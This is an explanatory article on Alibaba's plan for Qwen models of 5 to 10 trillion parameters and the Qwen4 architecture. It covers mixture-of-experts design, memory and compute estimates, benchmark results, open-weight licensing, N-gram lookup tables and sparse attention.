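# Alibaba's plan for Qwen models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and the Qwen4 teaser

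## Alibaba, Qwen and what a parameter count measures

Qwen is a family of artificial intelligence models from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. On 22 September 2026 Alibaba announced that two future generations, Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are set during training, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. Alibaba's flagship at the time, Qwen3.8-Max, had 2.4 trillion, so the planned models would be roughly two to four times as large, as The Business Times noted in *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*. The generation in between, Qwen4, was already in training, according to Alibaba's press release (2026). On 6 November the Qwen team posted a teaser for Qwen4, a poster with an unfinished line of classical Chinese, which 凤凰网 (Phoenix) described in *阿里新一代大模型曝光，全球开发者抢测Qwen4*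 (2026). A preview of Qwen4-Max followed on 11 November and the finished model on 16 November, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* (2026). Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same headline figure as Qwen3.8-Max. The plan for 5 to 10 trillion applies to the later Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, not to the model in the teaser.

Alibaba grew large in e-commerce. Its cloud computing arm, Alibaba Cloud, rents out computing power and sells access to the Qwen models. In March 2026, after the surprise departure of the research lead Junyang Lin, Alibaba moved the team that builds the models into a new business unit directly under the chief executive, Eddie Wu, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba consolidates AI efforts under new business unit led by CEO*. Chen (2026), *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*, reports that in June the company merged Tongyi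 Lab, the lab behind Qwen, with a second lab to form Token Foundry, which Wu also leads directly. Dayiheng Liu has since become head of the Qwen language models, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Wu, who runs the organisation that has to build the larger models, presented the plan for them in September.

Alibaba sells Qwen models in several tiers. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026) described Max as the most powerful model, meant for complex tasks, Plus as a compromise between performance, speed and cost, and Flash as fast and cheap. The Max tier has the record parameter counts, and most people who use Qwen's smaller models never run anything near that size.

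### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model is a neural network, in which layers of units do simple calculations and pass on the results. A single unit might take in three numbers, multiply each by its own weight, add up the products and add a constant. That unit has four parameters: the three weights and the constant, called a bias. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters does the same sort of arithmetic on a much larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines parameters as numerical components, such as weights and biases, that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

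Text enters the network as tokens, often words or parts of words, from the model's fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.8-Max's vocabulary has about 248,000 entries, according to Qwen's description of the model. The network first looks up a list of 8,192 numbers for each token, and later layers change that list step by step. The lookup table has about 2 billion parameters (248,320 × 8,192), less than a thousandth of the model's total.

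Before training, the parameters have more or less random values. In pre-training, the first and most computationally intensive stage, the network receives stretches of text and computes, at each point, the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have made that token more probable, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, which Bengio and colleagues say takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A second stage, post-training, adjusts the same parameters further, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model.

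The parameter count therefore measures how much a model can store. It does not measure the amount or quality of the training text, or what happened in post-training, so two models with equal counts can differ greatly in ability.

A finished model is essentially a file of numbers. Its developer can publish the file as open weights, as Alibaba did with the text version of Qwen3.8-Max, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model. Alternatively, the developer can keep the file private and sell access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the developer's servers. Alibaba chose this for Qwen4-Max and promised open weights only for smaller versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

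### How a mixture of experts works

A dense network, the simplest kind, uses practically every parameter to process every token, so doubling its size doubles the arithmetic for each token. The largest Qwen models avoid this with a mixture of experts, which splits a large part of each layer into many small sub-networks, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. A token arrives as its list of numbers. A small component, the router, multiplies the list by weights of its own and produces one score for each expert, say 2, 1, 0 and −1. The layer keeps the two highest scores, and the other two experts do nothing for this token. A standard formula then converts the two remaining scores into shares that add up to one. Here the first expert gets e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and the second gets about 0.27. Both experts process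 the token's list, and each produces a new list of the same length. The layer multiplies the first result by 0.73 and the second by 0.27, adds the two together, and adds that sum to the list that came in. The outcome goes on to the next layer, which has its own router and its own experts and makes a fresh selection. (Designs differ in the details of the scoring, but not in this basic sequence.)

Training adjusts the router's weights along with the model's other parameters, so the experts divide the work in whatever way improved the predictions. Nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry, as the word "expert" misleadingly suggests. The router selects experts for each token in each layer, which news reports sometimes blur. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, for example, describes the design as engaging only the necessary portions of the model for particular tasks. Qwen3.8-Max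 has 92 layers with 512 experts each. In each layer, 10 of the 512 run for a given token, together with one shared expert that runs for every token. A single token therefore uses 920 selected experts across the model, and the next token in the same sentence may use largely different ones.

This is why a mixture of experts has two parameter counts. The total count covers all the parameters the model stores, and the active count covers those it uses to process one token. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active parameters, so it uses about 4% of its parameters for each token.

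That share is higher than the share of experts in use, which is only about 2%, because every token also passes through other parts of the model, chiefly the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Those parts account for a much larger share of the parameters in use than of the parameters stored. The dimensions that Qwen lists imply roughly 50 million parameters per expert, if each consists of the usual three tables of weights, and 512 such experts in each of 92 layers come to about 2.37 trillion. Nearly all of the model's parameters are therefore in experts that are idle at any given moment.

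Extra experts appeal to developers because they add parameters without adding computation per token. A dense model of 2.4 trillion parameters would need about 25 times as much computation per token as Qwen3.8-Max. NVIDIA, whose chips run the model, says the cost of serving it depends on the active parameters, not the full 2.4 trillion. This is correct for computation but leaves out memory, since all the experts have to stay readily accessible in case the next token needs them.

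The total and active parameter counts can also change independently. Qwen4-Max has the same total as Qwen3.8-Max, but the number of parameters active on each token fell by about a quarter, from 95 billion to 71 billion, according to figures in Mint.

### Estimating memory and training compute

The total and active parameter counts each lead to a simple estimate. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 100 billion total parameters, 10 billion of them active, on 10 trillion tokens.

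The first estimate concerns the memory that the weights occupy:

**memory for the weights = total parameters × bytes per parameter**

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the invented model takes up 200 gigabytes. Storing the parameters less precisely reduces this to 100 gigabytes at 8 bits each, or 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The number of active parameters doesn't affect these sizes.

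For Qwen3.8-Max the same calculation gives 4.8 terabytes at 16 bits, 2.4 at 8 bits and 1.2 at 4 bits. The real 4-bit version is somewhat larger than 1.2 terabytes because only selected layers are converted. These sizes determine how much hardware an operator needs. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, state that Qwen3.8-Max needs at least two server nodes with current high-end accelerators (chips built for AI computation) from Nvidia or AMD, or a single node in the 4-bit version. Lower precision could make the answers worse. In the developers' first checks, on two sets of mathematics problems, the 4-bit version scored slightly higher than the 8-bit one. That is somewhat reassuring, but two tests are limited evidence for a model meant for long and varied work.

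The rule gives a minimum because a running model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and longer text needs more. Training takes several times more memory than running the model, because the system typically also has to store the latest correction to each parameter and running averages of earlier corrections.

The second estimate concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers:

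**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations that training needs per parameter for each token. To make the prediction, the network multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The algorithm then traces the error backwards through the layers. For each parameter, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the correction to the previous layer, and how the error depends on the parameter itself, so that it can adjust the parameter. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six. Experts that the router did not select do no arithmetic for that token in either direction, so the formula should use the active parameter count.

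For the invented model, the result is 6 × 10 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the correct figure. The same mistake with Qwen3.8-Max would inflate the result about 25-fold.

Regulators use estimates of this kind. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI use training compute to help decide which models the EU's AI Act covers, and they include a method of calculating it from a model's architecture. One of their examples, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The guidelines put its training compute at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives the same figure.

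The formula is an approximation. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which involve no parameters but require a lot of computation when texts are very long. It also fits pre-training better than post-training, where a model may use computation to generate many trial answers that don't each lead to a full round of corrections.

Alibaba's announcement of 22 September gives one figure for Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Given that Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, this must be the total parameter count, so the memory rule applies to it directly. The announcement does not give the number of active parameters or training tokens, so any estimate of the models' training compute must assume both.

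## How Qwen grew from one trillion to 2.4 trillion parameters

Qwen passed one trillion parameters in September 2025, when Alibaba presented Qwen3-Max at its annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. Earlier that year, *The Future of Qwen* (Lin, 2025) had shown developers a flagship model with 22 billion active parameters and 235 billion in total, less than a quarter of Qwen3-Max's total.

According to Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3-Max: Just Scale it*, the model has over one trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The post doesn't give the number of active parameters, so the formula for training compute can't produce a total. It gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for every 10 billion active parameters.

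Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3-Max was trained without any spikes in the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the actual text. The loss should fall steadily, but in large runs it sometimes jumps, and the developers may then have to go back to a saved copy of the model or change the data. Alibaba Cloud attributes the smooth training to the mixture-of-experts design of the Qwen3 series, to which the team had added a new way of balancing the experts. Without some balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use to the loss. The Qwen team calculates this penalty over all the text the cluster processes in one step. If each chip had to balance its own small portion, a portion containing only code would have to be spread over all the experts, and none could specialise in code.

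Alibaba also made better use of its hardware. Training used a 30% larger share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity than it had for the previous Max model, Qwen2.5-Max (a relative increase, such as from 30% to 39%). The time lost to hardware failures fell by 80%. Both improvements matter more as models grow, since a larger model usually trains on more chips, and a fault in one chip can hold up all the others. Alibaba didn't publish the number of chips or the length of the run, so these comparisons don't show what a trillion-parameter model cost to train. Alibaba (2025) reports that it also doubled the capacity of its data-centre network, to 800 gigabits per second, for models of this size.

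### A new design, and the loss of the technical lead

Qwen3-Max kept the existing Qwen3 architecture. Alibaba tested the next one on a much smaller model, Qwen3-Next, which Qwen published on 11 September 2025. It had 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and combined two kinds of attention. This design cut training costs by more than 90% compared with dense models of similar performance, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025).

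In February 2026 Alibaba brought the mixed attention to Qwen3.5. The largest open-weight version had 397 billion total parameters, well under half as many as Qwen3-Max, and 17 billion active parameters.

Lin, who had led the technical work, announced his resignation shortly after midnight Beijing time on 4 March, about two weeks after the first Qwen3.5 release. By early afternoon Wu was speaking to staff at an emergency meeting, according to a report by the Chinese news site 36Kr, quoted in translation in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026). Other senior people also left, including Binyuan Hui, who led the work on coding models, and Bowen Yu, who led post-training research. Willison suspected that Lin resigned because a reorganisation had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge, but could not confirm it.

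The departures did not visibly slow the releases. Two Qwen3.6 models followed in April and Qwen3.7-Max in May. CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max agent model to tackle complex AI workflows* (2026) describes Qwen3.7-Max as a model for coding and office work. It is harder to tell whether the departures hurt quality, partly because Qwen3.8-Max still uses the architecture the team completed before Lin left.

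### The release of Qwen3.8-Max

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, according to *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?* (Nusca, 2026). The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that Moonshot's previous models, from Kimi K2 to K2.6, had one trillion parameters.

Three days later, on 19 July, the Qwen team announced Qwen3.8 in a post on X. The team gave the model's size as 2.4 trillion parameters, ranked it second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and promised open weights soon. The Indian Express (2026) reports that developers could already try a preview in Alibaba's coding tools, but that the company provided no other technical specifications. For two weeks, the total parameter count was the only public technical detail about the model. People could compare it with Kimi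 K3's, but the comparison was a poor measure of either model's ability.

Alibaba launched the finished model on 3 August. Its announcement, Alibaba (2026), added that the model has 95 billion active parameters and can take into account up to one million tokens of text at once (its context window). The model also accepts images and video. In one of the company's own tests, it worked for 16 days without human help on a software framework for AI agents, which Alibaba then published.

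Qwen released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on 12 August and those of a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, two days later. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the Max release as a response to Kimi K3 and says Alibaba had kept the weights of every earlier Max model private since the line began in January 2025.

### From 397 billion to 2.4 trillion

Qwen3.8-Max is essentially an enlarged Qwen3.5. It has the same number of experts per layer and uses the same number of them for each token, but it has 92 layers instead of 60 and represents each token with 8,192 numbers instead of 4,096. The figures for the older model come from *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF*, a download page for it.

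Qwen3.8-Max is about six times as large as Qwen3.5 because it has about one and a half times as many experts, each about four times as large. Qwen3.5 has 30,720 experts (60 × 512), and dividing its 397 billion parameters among them gives about 13 million each. Qwen3.8-Max has 47,104 experts with about 50 million parameters each.

The experts themselves grew, so computation per token did too. Active parameters rose from 17 billion to 95 billion, nearly as steeply as the total. Alibaba could have limited this increase by adding more experts of the old size and still using only ten per token.

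### Full and linear attention

Every fourth layer of Qwen3.8-Max uses full attention to relate tokens to one another, and the other 69 layers use linear attention.

In full attention, the layer computes three lists of numbers from each token, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents the information to look for in the earlier text, the key represents the kind of information the token can provide to later tokens, and the value represents the content it passes on. In the sentence "Marta lent Paul the car because she was travelling", when the layer processes "she", it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. A high sum indicates a good match, here presumably with "Marta". The layer converts the sums into shares that add up to one, much as a router does with its scores, and uses them to compute a weighted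 average of the values. The result adds information about Marta to the list of numbers for "she". Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, which can pick up different relationships.

This is precise but takes a lot of computation and memory. The thousandth token needs about a thousand comparisons and the millionth about a million, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total. The layer also has to keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory. Given the dimensions Qwen lists, each full-attention layer stores 2,048 numbers per token (4 heads × 256 numbers × 2, for a key and a value). At 16 bits per number, the 23 full-attention layers fill about 94 gigabytes for one user's text of a million tokens. If all 92 layers used full attention, they would fill about 377 gigabytes.

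Linear attention keeps no record of individual tokens. Each head has a table of fixed size, and the layer works every new token into it. Multiplying the table by a key returns, more or less, the value stored under that key. Qwen's models use a variant called Gated DeltaNet, which updates the table like this:

**new S = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ**

S is the table, and k and v are the new token's key and value (kᵀ is the key written as a row, which gives the product the same shape as the table). The factor α, between 0 and 1, shrinks the table's old contents. The shrunken table returns αSk for the new key, so the bracket is the difference between v and that result. The factor β sets how much of the difference the layer corrects. The layer writes nothing if β is 0, and if β is 1 and the key has length 1, looking up the same key afterwards returns exactly v. The network calculates both factors for each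 token, so it can learn in training which tokens to store and when to clear out old material. The layer reads from the table by multiplying it by the token's query.

Linear attention takes the same amount of work for each token however long the text is. It is called linear because the total work therefore grows in proportion to the text's length. Its memory use stays fixed. In Qwen3.8-Max, a linear layer stores 128 tables of 128 × 128 numbers, about 2.1 million in all. A full-attention layer stores that many numbers after only 1,024 tokens, or a couple of pages.

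But a fixed-size table can't hold everything. With keys of 128 numbers, one table can store at most 128 entries without them interfering with one another. A linear layer can carry the gist of a long report forward but may lose an invoice number from its third page. The full-attention layers can still find the number because they keep the key and value of every token.

The savings are large but incomplete because the remaining full-attention layers still need more memory for longer texts. In a test setup described in vLLM's guide to running Qwen3.8, the memory set aside for this purpose was enough for 25 simultaneous requests of 262,144 tokens each, or 506 of 9,240 tokens each.

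### Scores and costs at launch

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. In the version current at launch, half the weight went to three tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rest covered scientific questions, factual knowledge, programming and long documents.

The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Qwen3.8-Max scored 56 at launch, ten points more than Qwen3.7-Max and one less than Kimi K3. Later in August, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gave all three models slightly higher scores.

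| Model | Score at launch of Qwen3.8-Max | Score later in August | Cost per task at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 46 | 47 | $0.53 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 | 58 | $1.14 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 60 | $0.86 |

The models had probably not improved in the meantime. On 6 August Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade several of the tests and updated another test, which raised scores slightly across the board. It later changed the index far more, and an updated Qwen3.8-Max from September scores only 34 on a version with mostly different and harder tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*. Comparing scores from different versions of the index cannot show whether a model got better or worse.

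Kimi K3 was thus slightly ahead overall, but Qwen3.8-Max led on GDPval-AA, which compares models head-to-head on office and professional tasks, with 1,739 points to Kimi K3's 1,685. The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which a 54-point lead corresponds to winning about 58% of the comparisons. On a knowledge test, Kimi K3 answered 46% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis, against about 31% for Qwen3.8-Max. Kimi K3 has only about a sixth more parameters, so size alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

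Qwen3.8-Max also cost more per task, although Alibaba charged less per token than Moonshot and had just lowered its prices. This is because the model took more steps. On GDPval-AA it took 64 per task, compared with 14 for Qwen3.7-Max, The Decoder reports, and the test sends the model the entire conversation so far at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, 64 steps require about 20 times as much input as 14. The actual increase was 15-fold. Part of the gain in the score therefore came from using more computation, which users pay for on every task.

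Accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 31% from Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max, but the hallucination rate rose from 23% to 40%. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share where it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Out of 100 questions, Qwen3.7-Max would get about 31 right and 16 wrong and decline the other 53, while Qwen3.8-Max would get about 31 right and 28 wrong. The increase has little effect on the index, because avoiding hallucinations counts for only 4% of the total.

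Alibaba called Qwen3.8-Max its largest model to date, so Qwen3.7-Max must have been smaller. Alibaba also changed the training between the two models, so it is impossible to tell from the published results how much of the ten-point gain came from size. The big gains were in long tasks with many steps. In Qwen's own tests, the score on DeepSWE, a set of demanding programming tasks, rose from 21.6 to 56.6, while the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only rose from 92.4 to 92.6. GPQA had little room left for improvement, but Humanity's Last Exam had plenty, and the score without tools only rose from 41.4 to 43.6. Alibaba had expanded its training for long tasks, rewarding the model for good results in simulated workplaces that ranged from a single file to folders full of documents and from short jobs to ones lasting days. Lin had named this kind of training as a priority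 in 2025.

### What the open weights leave out

The version that anyone can download does less than the one Alibaba sells. It handles only text, and operators cannot turn on image processing because the files do not include the weights for it. It always writes out its reasoning before it answers, whereas customers of the hosted version can turn this off to get faster and cheaper replies. It also lacks the built-in tools.

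The open version's context window is 262,144 tokens by default instead of one million. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists this as a limitation, but Qwen says operators can extend the window to about 1.01 million tokens. In practice, the memory needed for the full-attention layers limits the window.

Alibaba released the Qwen3.8-Max weights under its own licence, while Qwen3.8-27B came with all its features and the standard Apache 2.0 licence. The Max licence resembles the permissive MIT licence but adds two conditions. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that earn more than $50 million a year from hosting it for others, or from coding assistants built on it, need a separate agreement with Alibaba. Most users will fall well below these thresholds. The second condition applies mainly to large cloud providers,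 which would compete with Alibaba's own service. They are among the few companies with enough hardware to run a model of 2.4 trillion parameters at scale.

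## The Qwen4 architecture, published early in August 2026

On 26 August 2026, two weeks after releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much smaller model with a new design. In the model card, the description that comes with the download, the Qwen team calls it an experimental preview of the Qwen4 architecture. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF* reproduces the card. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, Alibaba released the preview early to give developers time to prepare for the full Qwen4 family.

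A program that runs language models needs new code for every new component, and slow code can cancel out the savings a component is meant to bring. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post by the developers of one such program, SGLang, describes the new code they wrote for each of the main changes with engineers from Qwen, Nvidia and AMD. Alibaba had also published an architecture ahead of the main models in 2025, when it released Qwen3-Next before Qwen3.5. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* named longer texts and larger total parameter counts as two major trends, and said the company had designed that architecture to handle both more efficiently.

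LMSYS announced the release as that day's news on 26 August, in a post with co-authors from Qwen, and Willison (2026) described test runs of the model the same day in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*. Some reports, including a blog post by Yotta Labs (2026), therefore can't be right in dating the release to 28 August. The model card gives only the month.

The main network, or backbone, has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. A table of N-gram embeddings has another 51 billion, and an add-on that drafts several tokens ahead for the backbone to check has 4 billion. SemiAnalysis points out that the headline figure of 125 billion covers only the backbone. Including the table brings the total to 176 billion. A parameter count for this kind of model is therefore ambiguous unless the developer states whether it includes the table.

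In other respects the backbone resembles a small Qwen3.8-Max. It has 48 layers instead of 92, but each layer has the same number of experts and uses the same number for each token. The experts contain 121 billion of the 125 billion parameters, according to a user's count from the published files, posted on Qwen's download page. Three out of four layers still use linear attention. Qwen changed the remaining full-attention layers and the connections between layers, and added the table.

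### Fetching a phrase from a table

A language model normally has to work out what a familiar phrase refers to every time the phrase occurs. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, cites an example from earlier research, the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers of the model studied, the list of numbers for the token "Wales" represents a country. By the fifth layer it represents the wife of the Prince of Wales, and it doesn't represent Diana specifically until the sixth. Since the phrase almost always means the same thing, the model could look up a stored list of numbers for it and use those layers for something harder.

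An N-gram is a sequence of N tokens, and an N-gram embedding is the list of numbers that a model stores for one. To find the right list, the model turns the last two or three tokens into an address in the table. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, use a simple formula for this. For an invented vocabulary of 100 tokens, it is:

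**address = (last token + 100 × token before it) mod number of rows**

"Mod" means the remainder after division. Suppose "hot" is token 17, "dog" is token 42 and the table has 97 rows. When the model processes "dog" in "hot dog", it calculates 42 + 1,700 = 1,742. Dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 93, so the model fetches row 93. Converting any input into an address within a fixed range in this way is called hashing.

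The model then adds the fetched row to its internal state, the list of numbers for the current token:

**new state = old state + gate × fetched row**

If the state is (1, 2, 0), the row is (0.5, −1, 2) and the gate is 0.8, the new state is (1.4, 1.2, 1.6). The rows start out as arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them like any other parameters. Each time "hot dog" appears in the training text, training shifts row 93 towards values that improve the prediction of what follows.

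The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the row fits the context. The model multiplies a transformed version of the row by the current state, number by number, and adds up the products, much as attention compares a key with a query. A high sum gives a gate near 1. In "After an hour in the sun, the hot dog", the gate should be low, since the stored meaning is probably wrong. In a trained model, Cheng and colleagues found high gate values at the end of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

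### When two phrases share an address

Hashing is necessary because there are too many possible phrases to give each its own row. Qwen's vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens allows about 62 billion pairs and 15 quadrillion triples, so some phrases must share an address. In the example, if "tax" is token 49 and "form" is token 43, "tax form" gives 4,943, which also leaves a remainder of 93. Both phrases then fetch the same row, and training on either one adjusts it. The row ends up as a compromise, probably closer to what suits the more common phrase.

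Using several tables of different sizes largely solves the problem. In a second table with 89 rows, "hot dog" goes to row 51 and "tax form" to row 48. The model joins the rows from both tables end to end, so the combined lists differ even though one half is identical. The gate can also reduce the influence of a row that doesn't fit.

The number of rows also matters. With 300 rows, an exact multiple of the vocabulary size, the address would depend on the earlier token only through its remainder after division by three. A third of all the tokens that can precede "dog" would then lead to the same row. Liu and colleagues found that, in real text, collisions rose sharply whenever the table size came close to a multiple of the vocabulary size.

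LMSYS reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses 16 such tables, eight for the last two tokens and eight for the last three. Each row has 160 numbers, so one row from each table gives 2,560 numbers in total, the length of the list that represents a token in this model. The model card lists a table size of 20 million rows, and 16 × 20 million × 160 gives the 51.2 billion parameters.

### Many parameters, little computation

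For each token, the model fetches 2,560 numbers from a lookup table, or about 5 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A table with ten times as many rows would need ten times the storage, but the model would still fetch about 5 kilobytes per token. The calculations around the lookup use roughly 33 million parameters, about half a percent of the parameters active per token.

Idle experts don't require computation either, but they are much harder than an N-gram table to keep outside the accelerator's fast, expensive memory. A router selects experts based on the state that reaches its layer, so the system can't identify the ones it needs until just before it uses them. The experts are also large. At 16 bits, those selected for a single token across all 48 layers occupy about 4.7 gigabytes. The addresses in an N-gram table depend only on the tokens, so the system can calculate them before the first layer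 starts and fetch the rows from the server's ordinary memory while that layer runs. This is why Qwen placed the lookup in the second layer.

LMSYS tested this on four Nvidia H200 accelerators. Moving the table to ordinary memory reduced the weights on each accelerator from about 90 to 65 gigabytes. This freed space for the attention data of 3.28 million tokens instead of 1.84 million. Speed was practically unchanged, but the test involved at most four simultaneous requests. Cheng and colleagues used a heavier load of 512 texts and a table of 100 billion parameters, which slowed two small models by 1.9% and 2.8%. Both models were dense, so the test did not include the extra data traffic between accelerators that a large mixture of experts causes.

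### A table instead of experts, or in addition to them?

Parameters that need little compute are still only worth adding if they improve the model. The strictest test compares two models of equal size, one with all its spare parameters in experts and one with some of them in a table. DeepSeek, Meituan and Qwen each ran such a comparison, but their results differed.

DeepSeek's two models each had 26.7 billion total and 3.8 billion active parameters and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. For the second, Cheng and colleagues reduced the number of selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55 and put the 5.7 billion parameters this freed into a table. Meituan's two models each had 68.5 billion parameters, and one of them had 31.4 billion of these in a table. Qwen's test is in its technical report on the new architecture, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues,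 2026). Qwen tried several table sizes, and the results below are for the one with the lowest loss. In each cell, the first score is for the model with experts only.

| | DeepSeek | Meituan | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of parameters in the table | 21% | 46% | 25% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 → 60.4 | 64.8 → 64.0 | 68.3 → 67.7 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 58.0 → 62.7 | 64.1 → 67.2 | 70.8 → 70.7 |
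| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 → 55.9 | 38.5 → 43.7 | 65.7 → 65.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 → 60.6 | 50.0 → 50.5 | 74.8 → 73.7 |

The table lowered the loss in all three comparisons. It also improved DeepSeek's model on every benchmark and Meituan's on nine of eleven, but Qwen saw no clear gain. The cause of this difference is unclear, because the three companies used different architectures and training data. Training length alone does not seem to explain it, because the table still helped Meituan's model after roughly 290 to 450 tokens per active parameter. Qwen trained its test models on 300, and DeepSeek used only about 70.

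DeepSeek's largest gains were in reasoning, which is odd for a component that stores phrases. Cheng and colleagues argue that the lookup takes over work from the early layers and so makes the model effectively deeper. They compared the internal states of models with and without the table, and found that the fifth layer of the model with it most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without it. When they switched the table off after training, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, but 93% on a reading test where the answers are in the text. The 29% figure probably exaggerates how much knowledge is in the table, since the model had never trained without it.

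Even the favourable studies found limits. DeepSeek got the lowest loss with 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters in the table. Liu and colleagues found that a table beats extra experts only in a model that already has many experts for its active size, and they recommend putting at most half of all parameters in the table. The table's advantage grew with wider layers but shrank once the model had more than 20 of Meituan's double layers. Both findings come from models with at most 1.3 billion active parameters, so they are a weak guide to the best share in a model with trillions of parameters.

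Qwen concluded that the table should be used in addition to the experts. In a second test, Qiu and colleagues kept the experts unchanged and added a table with 50 times as many entries as the vocabulary. The MMLU score rose from 62.8 to 64.7 and GSM8K from 59.2 to 64.0. Quadrupling the number of entries lowered the loss further, but GSM8K fell to 63.0. Only the Chinese tests kept improving, with C-Eval rising from 66.9 without a table to 72.1 with the first table and 74.9 with the larger one. The table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has about 80 times as many entries as the vocabulary, near the point where most of the benefits had levelled off.

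### Qwen Sparse Attention

The twelve full-attention layers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use a method Qwen calls Qwen Sparse Attention. They first make a rough selection of tokens and then apply full attention only to those, so they no longer compare each token with the whole text before it.

A small component, the indexer, divides the earlier text into blocks of four tokens. It computes a key of 128 numbers for each token and averages the four keys in a block into one. For a new token, it computes four queries, compares each with every block's key, and adds up the four results for each block, counting negative ones as zero. The second stage selects the 512 blocks with the highest totals, along with up to three recent tokens that don't yet fill a block, and applies ordinary attention to the original keys and values of these tokens, at most 2,051 in all.

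For the millionth token, the model makes 250,000 quick comparisons and about 2,000 full ones instead of a million full ones. At that length, the attention calculation is 7.6 times as fast when the model reads its input and 4.9 times as fast when it writes, according to Qiu and colleagues. The whole model speeds up by less, because the experts and the linear-attention layers take as long as before. The total work still grows with the square of the text's length, since the model must compare each new token with every earlier block, but it is much less than with full attention.

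Sparse attention reduces how much stored data the model reads, but not the memory it needs. The system has to keep the keys and values of all tokens, because any of them could be selected later, and it has to store the block keys as well. After a text of 262,144 tokens, the model reads about 0.25 gigabytes of attention data for each token it writes, according to the count on Qwen's download page. Everything the twelve layers store comes to about 6.4 gigabytes.

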